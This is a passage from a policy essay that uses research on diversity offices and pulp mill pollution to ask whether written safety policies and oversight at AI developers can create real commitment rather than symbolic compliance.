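The best evidence that standing matters comes from American employers. Edelman had found that their equal opportunity offices could be largely symbolic. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little by themselves to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Giving particular people responsibility for the goal, through a committee, a staff position or a formal plan, had the broadest effects, and training also worked better in those workplaces. The employers chose their own programs, so the more committed ones may have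 chosen the more effective structures. Still, the results suggest that a required office can change outcomes if its staff are held responsible for them.

The evidence from AI companies is less complete. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work had become more routine, but they also call for more research that follows companies over time, which we would need to tell whether routine work becomes effective. They suggest that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build up staff and skills early. They also want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, so they evidently don't expect procedures to be enough.

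Research on companies that do more than the law requires is mixed. *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) describes an older view that companies obey regulations either to avoid penalties or because they see the rules as a measure of what society expects. If the second motive is common, a law can change what managers consider normal, and they may follow it even where inspectors can't see.

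The pulp mills went well beyond their legal duties. At the nine mills where Kagan and colleagues could make the comparison, discharges of organic pollution averaged 38% of what the permits allowed. Yet the mills under the more punitive American system were not cleaner overall than the others. Managers' attitudes and daily practices predicted pollution much better than the regulatory system did. The researchers sorted the mills by their managers' commitment before analyzing the pollution figures. The most committed group, the "True Believers", averaged about 1,290 kilograms of organic pollution a day, compared with about 3,610 for the "Committed Compliers".

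This gives some hope that commitment can grow inside a company, but it doesn't show that paperwork creates it. Kagan and colleagues warn that companies can adopt formal environmental plans for mainly symbolic reasons, so they looked at what managers did. They can't explain why some mills became more committed than others. Mills whose owners had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more committed managers later, so commitment may partly depend on what a company can afford. The possible causes are hard to separate with only 14 mills, some of them chosen for their good reputations.

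Outside pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. Two of the mills operated in the same American state under the same regulators. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, and its environmental manager met activists two or three times a month. The other was the main employer in a small company town. The city mill discharged about 1,270 kilograms of organic pollution a day. The company-town mill discharged about 4,730, even after the researchers adjusted its figure for a dirtier process it also used.

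Outsiders can't notice a skipped test at an AI developer the way a mill's neighbors could smell its pollution. Published frameworks and incident reports could give them something to react to, and the Midas Project already acts a little like the mill's activists. But it has to work from documents that the developers write, whereas mills had to monitor and report their discharges in units that anyone could compare with the permit.

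Cost also limited what the most willing mills would do. In a related paper, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton say that social pressure sometimes pushes companies into measures unlikely to be profitable, but that there are limits to how unprofitable these can be. One Canadian mill invested $1 billion in new facilities and for a time made paper without chlorine. The paper was cream instead of bright white and cost more, so too few customers wanted it. The mill lost money and went back to using some chlorine, though it remained one of the cleanest in the study. Managers at other mills regarded the chlorine-free paper as an experiment not to repeat.

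This fits Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, where a written policy helped staff build better defenses against misuse, but the policy's promise to pause did not last.

Kagan and colleagues think pollution from the pulp industry declined mainly because governments periodically tightened the rules, though habits also helped. The industry took from 1959 to 1988 to cut organic pollution per ton of pulp by 90%. A safety team at an AI company may have only a few months to establish a habit before the next model needs a different test.
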